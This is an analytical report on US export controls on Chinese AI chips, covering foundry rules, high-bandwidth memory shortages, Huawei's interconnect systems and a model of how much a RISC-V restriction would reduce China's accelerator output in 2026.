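The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia and Meta, which both put RISC-V cores in their accelerators. An authorised designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of certain other countries, mostly US allies, and have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Authorised status is meant to be temporary. Designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS (2026) moved the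 deadline to 31 December. After that, an applicant can be authorised for only 180 days.

Companies headquartered in China can't join the approved list because BIS reasoned that they might be pressured to give foundries false information to get restricted chips. Chinese companies could still use the two transistor counts, which let them keep ordering phone processors and other smaller chips from TSMC.

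### How the rule of November 2026 closed the other routes

BIS removed most of that freedom in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that also restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. The rule gives designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to the Korean newspaper ETNews, a transistor count no longer helps overcome it if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country in three US export-control groups, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

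| Way to overcome the presumption | Chinese designers, January 2025 | Chinese designers, since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Closed | Closed |
| Foundry confirms the transistor count | Open | Closed |
| Approved packager confirms the transistor count | Open | Closed |

ETNews says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia, splitting an AI chip into dies below the limit, and having the dies made in South Korea or Taiwan. A legitimate start-up in Singapore now faces the same obstacle, although it can apply to become an approved designer. A Chinese company can't, so its foundry apparently needs a licence to make any logic chip on these processes, however small.

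Suppose a Chinese company wants TSMC to make a RISC-V server processor with 20 billion transistors on a 5-nanometre process. Until November, the transistor count could have cleared it for export. Now TSMC would need a licence, and switching to another instruction set would not change that, just as it would not help with Alibaba's C950. Nvidia could order an identical processor from TSMC without having to use the transistor count to overcome the presumption.

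The change could also worsen SMIC's shortage. Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo were using TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. If BIS refuses licences for their processors, the companies may have to turn to SMIC. At the Kirin's die size and assumed 70 per cent yield, 20 million phone processors a year would need about 5,200 wafers a month, more than Huawei needs for all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

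## High-bandwidth memory and links between chips as limits

In late 2026, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than fabrication, is probably the binding constraint on Huawei's most capable accelerators. Chinese companies are using up the foreign HBM they bought before the United States cut off sales, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can't yet replace it in volume. Links between chips are a Chinese strength. Huawei joins hundreds or thousands of accelerators into one system to compensate for the weakness of each, but this takes more accelerators and therefore more memory.

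### Why memory limits the speed of text generation

As with Tenstorrent's Blackhole, the time it takes to read weights from memory limits how fast larger accelerators generate text. For each token, the accelerator has to read only the active weights, those that the token uses. A mixture-of-experts model keeps their number down because it contains many sub-networks (experts) and sends each token to only a few. For a single user, the highest possible speed is:

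`tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights`

Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Alibaba ran on its C950 processor, has 27 billion weights. If each weight takes up one byte and every token uses all of them, the accelerator reads 27 gigabytes per token. The table applies the formula to bandwidths from Epoch AI. The two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 have the same computing dies but different memory.

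| Accelerator | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read the weights | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 16.9 ms | 59 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4 | 6.8 ms | 148 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 3.4 ms | 296 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 22 | 1.2 ms | 815 |

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or 54 billion operations per token, and the 950DT can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The chip would finish the arithmetic in 0.05 milliseconds and spend the rest of the 6.8 milliseconds waiting for data. The control core's instruction set is not part of this calculation, so replacing the core would change the speed only if the new one failed to keep the memory busy.

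Operators reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. On the 950DT, the arithmetic for about 125 users would take as long as reading the weights. But the accelerator must also read each user's key-value cache, the stored intermediate results from the conversation so far, and users can't share these caches. If each cache took up 2 gigabytes (an invented figure), a 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory would have room for the weights and 58 caches. Reading all of this would take 36 milliseconds, compared with about 3 for multiplying by the weights, and each user would get 28 tokens per second.

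Bandwidth matters less during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, because the accelerator can handle many tokens each time it reads the weights from memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it slower memory that is easier to obtain. The company reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for training and generating text.

### How HBM is made and why stacking is difficult

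HBM gets its speed from a very wide connection. According to Notebookcheck, a stack of HBM3E, the type in many current accelerators, has a 1,024-bit interface that typically runs at 9.6 billion bits per second on each pin. That gives about 1.2 terabytes per second (1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 1,229 gigabytes). HBM2 was followed by HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and then HBM4, which Nvidia uses for Rubin.

*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) describes the main components of high-bandwidth memory (HBM): memory dies, a base die and the bonding that holds them together. Manufacturing takes four main steps.

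1. The memory maker produces wafers of DRAM, the type of memory that ordinary computers use. It etches narrow holes into the silicon, 3 to 5 micrometres wide, and fills them with metal to connect each die to those above and below it.
2. It grinds the wafers down to a thickness of tens of micrometres and cuts them into dies.
3. It stacks 8 or 12 dies on a base die, which routes signals in and out, and bonds them together.
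4. A packaging company places the finished stacks beside the computing dies on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense wiring.

One bad layer can ruin an HBM stack. If each layer had a 95 per cent chance of working after bonding, 66 per cent of 8-high stacks would work (0.95⁸) but only 54 per cent of 12-high ones. Testing the dies first removes some bad ones but can't detect later damage. Very thin dies warp, and heat from the lower layers has to escape through the layers above. Zakaria describes HBM failures as the most common cause of AI chip failures.

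Samsung and Micron bond the memory dies one at a time with a film in between. SK hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This is faster and removes heat better, but it makes warping harder to control. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK hynix's method. SK hynix spent years developing its compound with a Japanese supplier, which sells it to no other memory maker. Zakaria expects CXMT to need years of similar work to reach high yields.

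CXMT's later obstacles involve lithography. In 2025 its DRAM process was three generations behind the leaders. Zakaria thought it could advance two more generations with DUV machines, far enough for HBM4 but probably not for the version after that. The best HBM4 base dies are also made on advanced logic processes, so producing them would take up SMIC capacity that accelerators need. A cheaper 12-nanometre base die would work but would make the memory slower or less efficient.

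### The control of December 2024 and the stockpile

Until the end of 2024, Chinese accelerator designers could buy HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the same three companies that supplied Nvidia. Earlier US controls largely left out memory sold separately. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains how a rule published on 2 December 2024 changed this.

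The rule covers memory that delivers more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack area. For a 110-square-millimetre stack, the limit is about 360 gigabytes per second, less than a third of what HBM3E delivers. In practice, the rule blocks HBM2E and everything newer. Chinese customers can still buy HBM2, but only directly from the maker and not for use in AI chips.

Sellers need a licence, which the US government refuses by default. The requirement also covers sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It applies to the South Korean makers because they use American manufacturing equipment, which brings their products under the US foreign direct product rule.

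Chinese companies bought large quantities of HBM before the rule took effect. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* relays a report that they acquired 7 million Samsung HBM chips, probably worth more than $1 billion, in the last month before it did. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks over the last few months of 2024. Both figures can be right because the second covers a longer period.

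An Ascend 910C uses eight of these stacks, so 13 million could supply 1.6 million accelerators, or 1.3 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stockpile and used most of it by the end of 2025. It calculates that the rest could supply about 280,000 more 910Cs and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Some HBM still reaches China illegally. Epoch AI estimates the amount from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, but calls the result highly speculative.

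### CXMT's progress and Huawei's own memory

Reports in 2026 disagreed about whether CXMT would mass-produce HBM3 that year. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relayed a Korean report that the company would mass-produce 8-high HBM3 in 2026 and was converting about 20 per cent of its DRAM output to HBM. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited another Korean report that HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production that year.

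At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory. According to The Investor, T-Head and Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors and might use it in products in 2027.

In late October, ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) cited a Reuters report that CXMT would start producing HBM3E even though little more than 20 per cent of its chips were usable. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) puts SK hynix's yield at roughly 70 per cent. At a 25 per cent yield, CXMT would need 2.8 times as many wafers as SK hynix to make the same number of chips.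 Its willingness to start production at such low yields suggests that its customers have few alternatives.

Huawei's position is harder to assess because it sells accelerators with its own brand of memory. In September 2025, it announced that the 950PR would have in-house HBM (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*). Epoch AI doubts that this is HBM in the usual sense, because the 950PR has only half the bandwidth of the older 910C and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the computing dies for HBM. It thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, which is used in phones and laptops and which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

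The 950DT's memory performs much more like advanced HBM, at about 1 terabyte per second per stack. Its origin is unclear. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that Huawei had not named a source and that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume.

The first cluster built on Huawei's 950DT began operating in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), and the project cost about $150 million. If each 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the cluster can have at most 7,500 of them, which is little evidence of mass production.

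### How many accelerators the memory allows

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, divided by memory source as follows.

| Source of memory | Accelerator | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
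| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

Half of these accelerators have no HBM, and foreign companies made the HBM in about two-thirds of the rest. Only 16 per cent of the total use Chinese HBM.

A rough calculation from CXMT's wafers gives a similar number. The 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT has 32 DRAM dies, in four stacks of eight. If each die covers 110 square millimetres, about 580 fit on a wafer. The next table assumes that every good die goes into a 950DT and that 80 per cent of the finished packages work.

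| HBM wafers a month | 25% memory yield | 40% yield | 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.4 million a year | 0.6 million | 1.1 million |
| 30,000 | 1.3 million a year | 2.1 million | 3.6 million |

The two rows are based on a SemiAnalysis forecast, also used by Epoch AI, that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so the wafers used in 2026's accelerators come from a period when production averages at most about 9,000 a month. With a 25 per cent yield and three-quarters of the output going to Huawei, that is enough for about 290,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's figure is 240,000 from CXMT and XMC together. Both figures may be too high, because Downing reports that nobody in China makes HBM in volume, which is hard to reconcile with such a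 rapid increase in production.

The second row shows why the shortage could ease in 2027, even if yields stay low. CXMT has enough wafers to put 30,000 a month into HBM. Notebookcheck puts its total capacity at about 200,000 a month, rising to 350,000 by the end of 2026, and 30,000 would be less than a tenth of that later figure. But moving wafers to HBM would leave CXMT with less ordinary memory to sell, and ordinary memory has also become scarce and expensive.

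Huawei's next accelerator will need much more memory. The Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Eight standard 12-high HBM3E stacks would provide exactly that, although Huawei may use something else. Eight such stacks contain 96 DRAM dies, three times as many as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, but the 960DT will have only twice the computing power. If memory remains scarce, replacing that version of the 950DT with the 960DT would reduce the total computing power Huawei can sell by a third.

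The best reason to think that HBM is the binding constraint is that Huawei designed half of its 2026 output around slower memory, which a company with enough HBM would have had little reason to do. Another million suitable stacks would allow about 200,000 more 950DTs, provided that SMIC could supply the dies. The conclusion is weaker for the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM and could be limited by dies or demand. Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 and 2028 assumes that HBM is the limit, so it isn't independent evidence for that conclusion.

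### Advanced packaging

Packaging joins the most expensive parts of an accelerator, so when a 950DT package fails, Huawei loses two good computing dies and four stacks of HBM. Raising the packaging yield from 80 to 90 per cent would let Huawei make 12.5 per cent more accelerators from the same amount of memory.

China is in a better position in packaging than in lithography. Its assembly companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI finds that US controls don't cover most of the machines for aligning and bonding dies, although they cover the tools that fill the vertical connections with metal. Chinese companies seem to be buying what they can. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. *Chinese semiconductor industry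 gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (Tom's Hardware) reports that three Chinese companies are developing their own machines for assembling HBM stacks.

Packaging capacity therefore doesn't appear to be a constraint in late 2026, though losses in packaging make the memory shortage worse. It could become one by 2028, when the Ascend 970's bigger packages will have more chances to fail. TSMC expects by then to offer packages with 14 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, which would give Nvidia more room for dies and memory.

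### What accelerators send to each other

In training, accelerators often each hold a copy of the same weights and process different text. Each calculates a correction to every weight, and they must average these corrections before the next step. At 2 bytes per correction, a model with 27 billion weights has 54 gigabytes of corrections, and the usual method makes each accelerator send about twice that. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU can send 108 gigabytes to others in its rack in 0.12 seconds, but would need 1.1 seconds over the slower network between racks. Software can reduce the wait by sending the first corrections while the accelerator is still calculating the others.

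Accelerators also share the work within a model. When several each multiply by part of a large matrix, they must combine their partial results before the next step can start. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts may be on different accelerators, so each token's data travels to the chosen experts and back in successive layers. These messages are small, and the delay in sending each one can matter more than the link's bandwidth.

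In a 2026 speech reported in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), Huawei's rotating chairman David Wang said that communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in clusters of conventional servers. According to a Huawei simulation, the utilisation of arithmetic units in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would be 2.75 times as high if the cluster were built from 4,096-accelerator systems instead of 8-accelerator servers. Another executive gave a smaller gain, from 20 to 35 per cent of peak speed, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026).

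The 2.75-fold gain is hard to reconcile with communication taking 40 per cent of training time, because eliminating communication completely would make training only 1.67 times as fast. A gain of 2.75 times would require communication to take at least 64 per cent of the time. The increase from 20 to 35 per cent, a factor of 1.75, is more plausible, but it would still mean that Huawei had removed nearly all of the waiting, unless communication originally took well over 40 per cent of the time.

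### CloudMatrix 384 and its successors

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, spreads 384 Ascend 910C accelerators over 16 racks. Copper cables connect nearby accelerators, and optical fibres carry data between racks. Nvidia's NVL72 puts 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack and connects them entirely with copper, which uses less power than optical fibre but works only over short distances. In both systems, all the accelerators can send data at full speed at the same time.

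The totals in the table are each accelerator's specifications multiplied by the number of accelerators in the system. The figure for the NVL72's 16-bit arithmetic is a 2025 estimate by SemiAnalysis, and the 2026 Huawei system is assumed to use 950DTs.

| System | Accelerators | Peak arithmetic (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link per accelerator (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, 2025 | 384 | 300 (16-bit) | 1,230 | 0.4 |
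| Nvidia NVL72 with Blackwell, 2025 | 72 | 180 (16-bit) | 580 | 0.9 |
| Ascend 950 system, 2026 | 1,024 | 2,050 (4-bit) | 4,100 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia NVL72 with Rubin, 2026 | 72 | 2,520 (4-bit) | 1,580 | 1.8 |

CloudMatrix beats Nvidia's NVL72, a system of the same date, on peak 16-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth, but it uses more than five times as many accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimated that CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the NVL72, and uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic. The disadvantage is greater with shorter number formats, which CloudMatrix's 910C chips mostly don't support. For 4-bit work, Tom's Hardware judges that Huawei needs about ten times as much floor space, power delivery and cooling as Nvidia.

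Electricity is still a small part of the cost. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run CloudMatrix for a year would cost about $390,000. Its 384 accelerators would cost $7.7 million at the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. A customer that can't buy Nvidia's chips can afford the extra power, if its data centre can get enough of it.

Huawei planned in 2025 to build a larger next system connecting 8,192 Ascend 950s, but Xinhua's *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026) gives 1,024 as the maximum for that generation. Huawei's design puts 64 accelerators in each rack and 16 racks in each group of 1,024, then joins eight groups with another layer of switches. The lower maximum suggests that Huawei has not yet delivered the switches that join the groups.

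Accelerators in these larger systems can't all communicate at full speed. Each 950 can send the 1 terabyte per second listed in the table into the shared network, but data for a distant accelerator may have to queue at several points along the way. Nvidia's Rubin rack provides its full 1.8 terabytes per second between any two of its 72 GPUs. Huawei does not publish its systems' bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half can send data to the other, so outsiders can't tell how much slower distant traffic is. Software can reduce the problem by assigning tasks that exchange data often to accelerators that are close together.

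In September 2026, Huawei unveiled the Atlas 960E, which will connect 4,096 Ascend 960 accelerators. Its main innovation is an optical engine called Hi-ONE, which turns electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the accelerator. Huawei (2026) says that 5,500 of these engines replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per accelerator. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, but the engines' stated capacity of 7.2 terabits per second each fits 48,000 better. Huawei also expects the system to be available 99.8 per cent of the time, which matters because optical modules fail more often than copper cables.

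### Whether links are still a shortage

TechNode reports that customers have deployed more than 1,000 of Huawei's 910C-based systems and that the 950 versions are in commercial use. If 1,000 of the 910C systems each had the full 384 accelerators, they would contain 384,000 in total, equal to more than 60 per cent of the 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in 2025. Huawei could hardly have connected so many if it had been short of switches or optical parts.

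Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive with Nvidia in large systems. Huawei has decades of experience with telecom networks, and it designs its own link protocol, UnifiedBus, along with the chips that use it. Some of those chips probably contain small control processors, whose instruction sets are not established. Even if they used RISC-V, Huawei could replace them, just as it could replace an accelerator's control cores. Interconnect therefore doesn't limit how many accelerators Huawei can use in late 2026, although it may limit how efficiently the largest systems train a model. This evidence is about Huawei, and smaller Chinese designers may not have links as good.

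Good links can't replace scarce memory, however. To match the 16-bit arithmetic of one Blackwell NVL72, Huawei needs about 230 Ascend 910Cs. These contain 1,840 stacks of HBM, more than three times the 576 in the Nvidia rack. The extra stacks give Huawei's customers more total memory and bandwidth, which helps with generating text.

Huawei's memory shortage may ease as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei could respond by giving each accelerator less memory and more computing dies, but SMIC's wafers might then become the scarcest input.

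## What a RISC-V restriction would add to existing controls

The US controls in force in December 2026 cover chips, rented computing, manufacturing equipment and memory, whatever the instruction set. A restriction on RISC-V would mainly delay some Chinese companies' designs. Such delays matter little while China lacks the memory or dies to build the designs it already has. Under the earlier supply estimates, even a severe restriction would barely change the number of accelerators China can make in late 2026. If memory and dies became plentiful, it could cut output by almost half, but only if Chinese companies obeyed it.

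### What the current controls measure

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly from their total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, and if a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its TPP would be the same if Nvidia replaced every RISC-V controller in the chip with an Arm one.

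A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more generally needs a licence for China, as do some slower chips that do a lot of arithmetic for their size. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licence applications for these chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B300 exceeds the TPP limit at about 54,000.

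The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers get. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that sending the chips there lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. BIS approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but its records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government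 was also limiting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and said most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Chinese companies could avoid the limits on chip sales by renting chips abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule narrowed that exemption. Its threshold is 12,000,000 TPP per data centre, or about 760 H200s or 220 B300s. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres linked to work as one count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by splitting the chips among buildings. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold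 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Other controls restrict what Chinese factories can buy, including lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, and more may follow. BIS planned to close gaps in the controls on parts for chipmaking machines, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In July, members of Congress were trying to add three more export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

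| Control | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|
| Chip sales | TPP, and TPP relative to chip area |
| Remote access | Total TPP that a data centre provides to Chinese companies |
| Equipment | The machine's capabilities, its buyer and the chips the buyer makes |
| HBM | Bandwidth relative to the area of the stack |
| Foundry services | Manufacturing process, transistor count and the designer's location |
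| Entity List | The identity of the buyer |

The closest existing control to one on instruction sets is the limit on Arm's fastest server cores, but it covers particular core designs, not the instruction set itself. Huawei, Biren and Sophgo are on the Entity List, so an American company already needs a licence to send any of them an unpublished core design. A new rule on RISC-V cores would therefore change little for these three companies.

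### Four forms a restriction could take

American lawmakers have asked for action on RISC-V several times but have not agreed on what form it should take. In 2023, the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed a licence requirement that would have covered RISC-V and any "other instruction set architecture". McCaul told Reuters that he would pursue legislation if BIS did not act (The Standard). The Commerce Department later replied that it was reviewing the risks (Tom's Hardware, *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*). Under the next administration, Senator Warner's office (2025) published a letter to Kessler about Chinese influence over open-source projects, including RISC-V.

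The government could restrict standards, core designs, software or finished chips. The table shows the estimated effect of each restriction on a Chinese accelerator that uses RISC-V only for control.

| What the US would restrict | What the project would lose | When | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards work with Chinese members | American help with future extensions | After two years or more | None |
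| American core designs | New cores, updates and support | Immediately | Up to a few months |
| Software contributions | Reviews and fixes from American engineers | Gradually, over a year or more | Little or none |
| Chips that contain RISC-V | Almost nothing that other controls still allow | Immediately | Little or none |

CSET thought the only clear option for BIS was to limit Americans' participation in RISC-V standards work, because RISC-V International is based in Switzerland and BIS can't stop it from publishing. Warner proposed a narrower limit that would apply where companies on the Entity List help govern a project. Two listed companies, Huawei and Phytium, had seats on RISC-V International's board.

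Chinese designers could keep using everything that RISC-V International has already ratified, including the vector extension. The main loss would be American help in finishing the matrix extensions. Projects that need matrix instructions today already have to use custom ones, and control cores don't need them. The effect would therefore come several years later, if the standard extensions arrived late or if American and Chinese engineers produced incompatible versions. Either outcome would harm chips that use RISC-V cores for arithmetic more than chips that use them only for control.

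BIS can regulate what Americans do, but CSET calls controls on RISC-V "legally tenuous" because work on the standard leads to a public document. American companies would lose influence over RISC-V, as they did over telecom standards in 2019, when controls on Huawei drove them out of the standards bodies and BIS had to create an exemption.

SiFive and Tenstorrent would need a licence to sell their core designs to Chinese companies. A project waiting for a SiFive core would lose it at once. A project that already had the files could probably keep using them, as Chinese designers kept using their installed EDA software in 2025, but would get no corrections or newer versions.

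Switching to a Chinese control core would take a few months, and switching to a Chinese vector core would take longer. A customer that had used SiFive's own matrix instructions would be in the worst position, because other companies' cores would not run them.

This restriction would be the easiest of the four to enforce, because each design has an owner that must deliver it, as with Arm's cores. Unless the rule also covered foreign designs, American suppliers would lose sales to competitors such as Alibaba and perhaps Andes in Taiwan.

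The US government could limit American contributions to RISC-V support in compilers, Linux and other open-source programs. A Chinese project could still use the versions it had and download whatever Americans continued to publish. An accelerator's control core needs little more than a compiler, and existing compilers already work.

Chinese engineers would mainly lose reviews and advice. Loongson benefited from such help with its compiler. But a shortage of reviewers would slow new features more than existing programs and would affect host processors more than accelerators.

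A RISC-V restriction would face a legal obstacle because BIS has historically treated most open-source technology as outside its rules, as Warner's letter acknowledges. It would also affect American companies such as Nvidia, which use many of the same tools as Chinese companies and would lose Chinese engineers' improvements or have to maintain a separate version.

Warner was also worried about PyTorch and a networking standard called Ultra Ethernet. Limiting work on PyTorch could affect accelerators that don't use RISC-V, including Huawei's, but it would face the same difficulty as restricting RISC-V, because anyone can download the published code.

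A rule against selling China finished chips that contain RISC-V would not stop a Chinese company from designing its own. The company might lose access to some small controllers for its circuit boards, but Chinese suppliers also make such controllers.

Since November 2026, foreign foundries have apparently needed a licence to make any Chinese logic chip on a 16-nanometre process or finer. A rule against manufacturing RISC-V chips for Chinese customers would therefore extend the controls only to older processes, which are poorly suited to advanced accelerators. SMIC could still make the chips in China. The United States could claim authority over them because SMIC uses American equipment, but it could hardly inspect them.

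BIS has written rules for foreign-made chips before, but a RISC-V restriction would require exporters and foundries to identify the instruction set of every controller, however small. It could also cost American companies a great deal, because Nvidia might need a licence even for products too slow to fall under the current controls.

None of the four forms of restriction would make a Chinese company give up RISC-V. A restriction would delay the company by a year or more only if it chose to obey a foreign ban on material it already had. It might obey if it feared losing access to foreign suppliers, but a company on the Entity List has less of that access to lose.

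### A simple model of output

A delay reduces China's output only if companies run out of designs to manufacture before they run out of parts. In the simplest model, yearly output is the smallest of four numbers:

`output = smallest of (dies, HBM, packaging, ready designs)`

The first three are the numbers of accelerators that each supply would allow. "Ready designs" is the number that Chinese companies could sell in a year if they had enough parts. Customers in China bought about 4 million accelerator cards in 2025, so 4 million is a rough starting point. A restriction reduces it as follows:

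`ready designs = 4 million × (1 − share of designs delayed × months of delay ÷ 12)`

The mild case assumes that T-Head, which supplies 16 per cent of Chinese-designed cards, is the only large supplier affected and needs three months to replace an American core. This delay removes 4 per cent of the ready designs (0.16 × 3/12) and leaves 3.84 million. There is no evidence that T-Head uses such a core, so the effect could be zero.

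The severe case assumes that every supplier whose control processors are unidentified uses RISC-V, which would put RISC-V in 51 per cent of cards. It also assumes that all suppliers using RISC-V obey a complete ban and need a year to switch. This would leave 1.96 million cards.

The next table combines these cases with the earlier estimates of dies and HBM, in millions of accelerators similar to the 96-gigabyte Ascend 950DT.

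| Supply of parts | Dies allow | HBM allows | Output, no restriction | Output, mild case | Output, severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| More HBM | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Plenty of both | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The die figures are the earlier ones for a 35 per cent yield, with low capacity in the first two rows and high capacity in the last. In the first row, CXMT puts 9,000 wafers a month into HBM at a yield of 25 per cent. The second row raises this to 30,000 wafers at the same yield, and the last keeps 30,000 wafers but raises the yield to 70 per cent. Packaging doesn't appear to be scarce, so the model assumes that it never limits output. The other figures already account for the 20 per cent of packages that fail.

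In the first row, China has ten times as many ready designs as sets of memory, so a restriction would have to remove 90 per cent of the designs before output fell. In the second row, where dies are the scarcest input, the threshold is 70 per cent. In the last row it is 10 per cent, and the severe case cuts output by 46 per cent.

The starting figure of 4 million may be too high, because many of the cards sold in 2025 were less powerful than a 950DT, and not all of those would have needed such a chip as a replacement. With a starting figure of 2 million, the severe case would reduce output in the second row from 1.2 million to 0.98 million and would still have no effect in the first row.

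The first row covers only Chinese HBM. Adding Huawei's accelerators that use foreign HBM or slower memory would raise the total but not the damage from a restriction, because those accelerators don't rely on RISC-V for their arithmetic.

### When a delay would still cost something

In the model, if one company's design is late, another company uses the dies and memory instead. That seems likely for the dies, because 15 Chinese chipmakers are competing for SMIC's capacity. If nobody else could use the parts, up to 4 per cent of the year's output would be late in the mild case and 51 per cent in the severe one.

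Some of that output would be delayed rather than lost. A company can store HBM until its design is ready, then use it if it can get extra dies. But if SMIC's machines stand idle for a month, the unused capacity can't be saved for later.

A delay can also reduce the computing power of each accelerator. A company waiting for its new design will probably keep making the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new chip would do 50 per cent more work with the same memory. The old chip would then do a third less work than the new one. China would lose about 1.3 per cent of the year's computing power in the mild case (4 per cent × 1/3) and 17 per cent in the severe case.

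This loss can occur even when memory is scarce, so it is the main way a restriction could harm China in 2026. It occurs only if the new design does more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory than the old one, which isn't always true. The 96-gigabyte Ascend 950DT, for example, does more arithmetic per gigabyte than its planned successor, the 960DT, will. If a RISC-V chip had a similar successor, delaying that successor would not reduce the total arithmetic China could do, although each older accelerator would have less memory for large models.

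A RISC-V restriction would likely reduce the computing power that Chinese designers can produce in late 2026 by between zero and about 1 per cent. The estimate depends more on whether companies would obey a ban than on any detail of the instruction set.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

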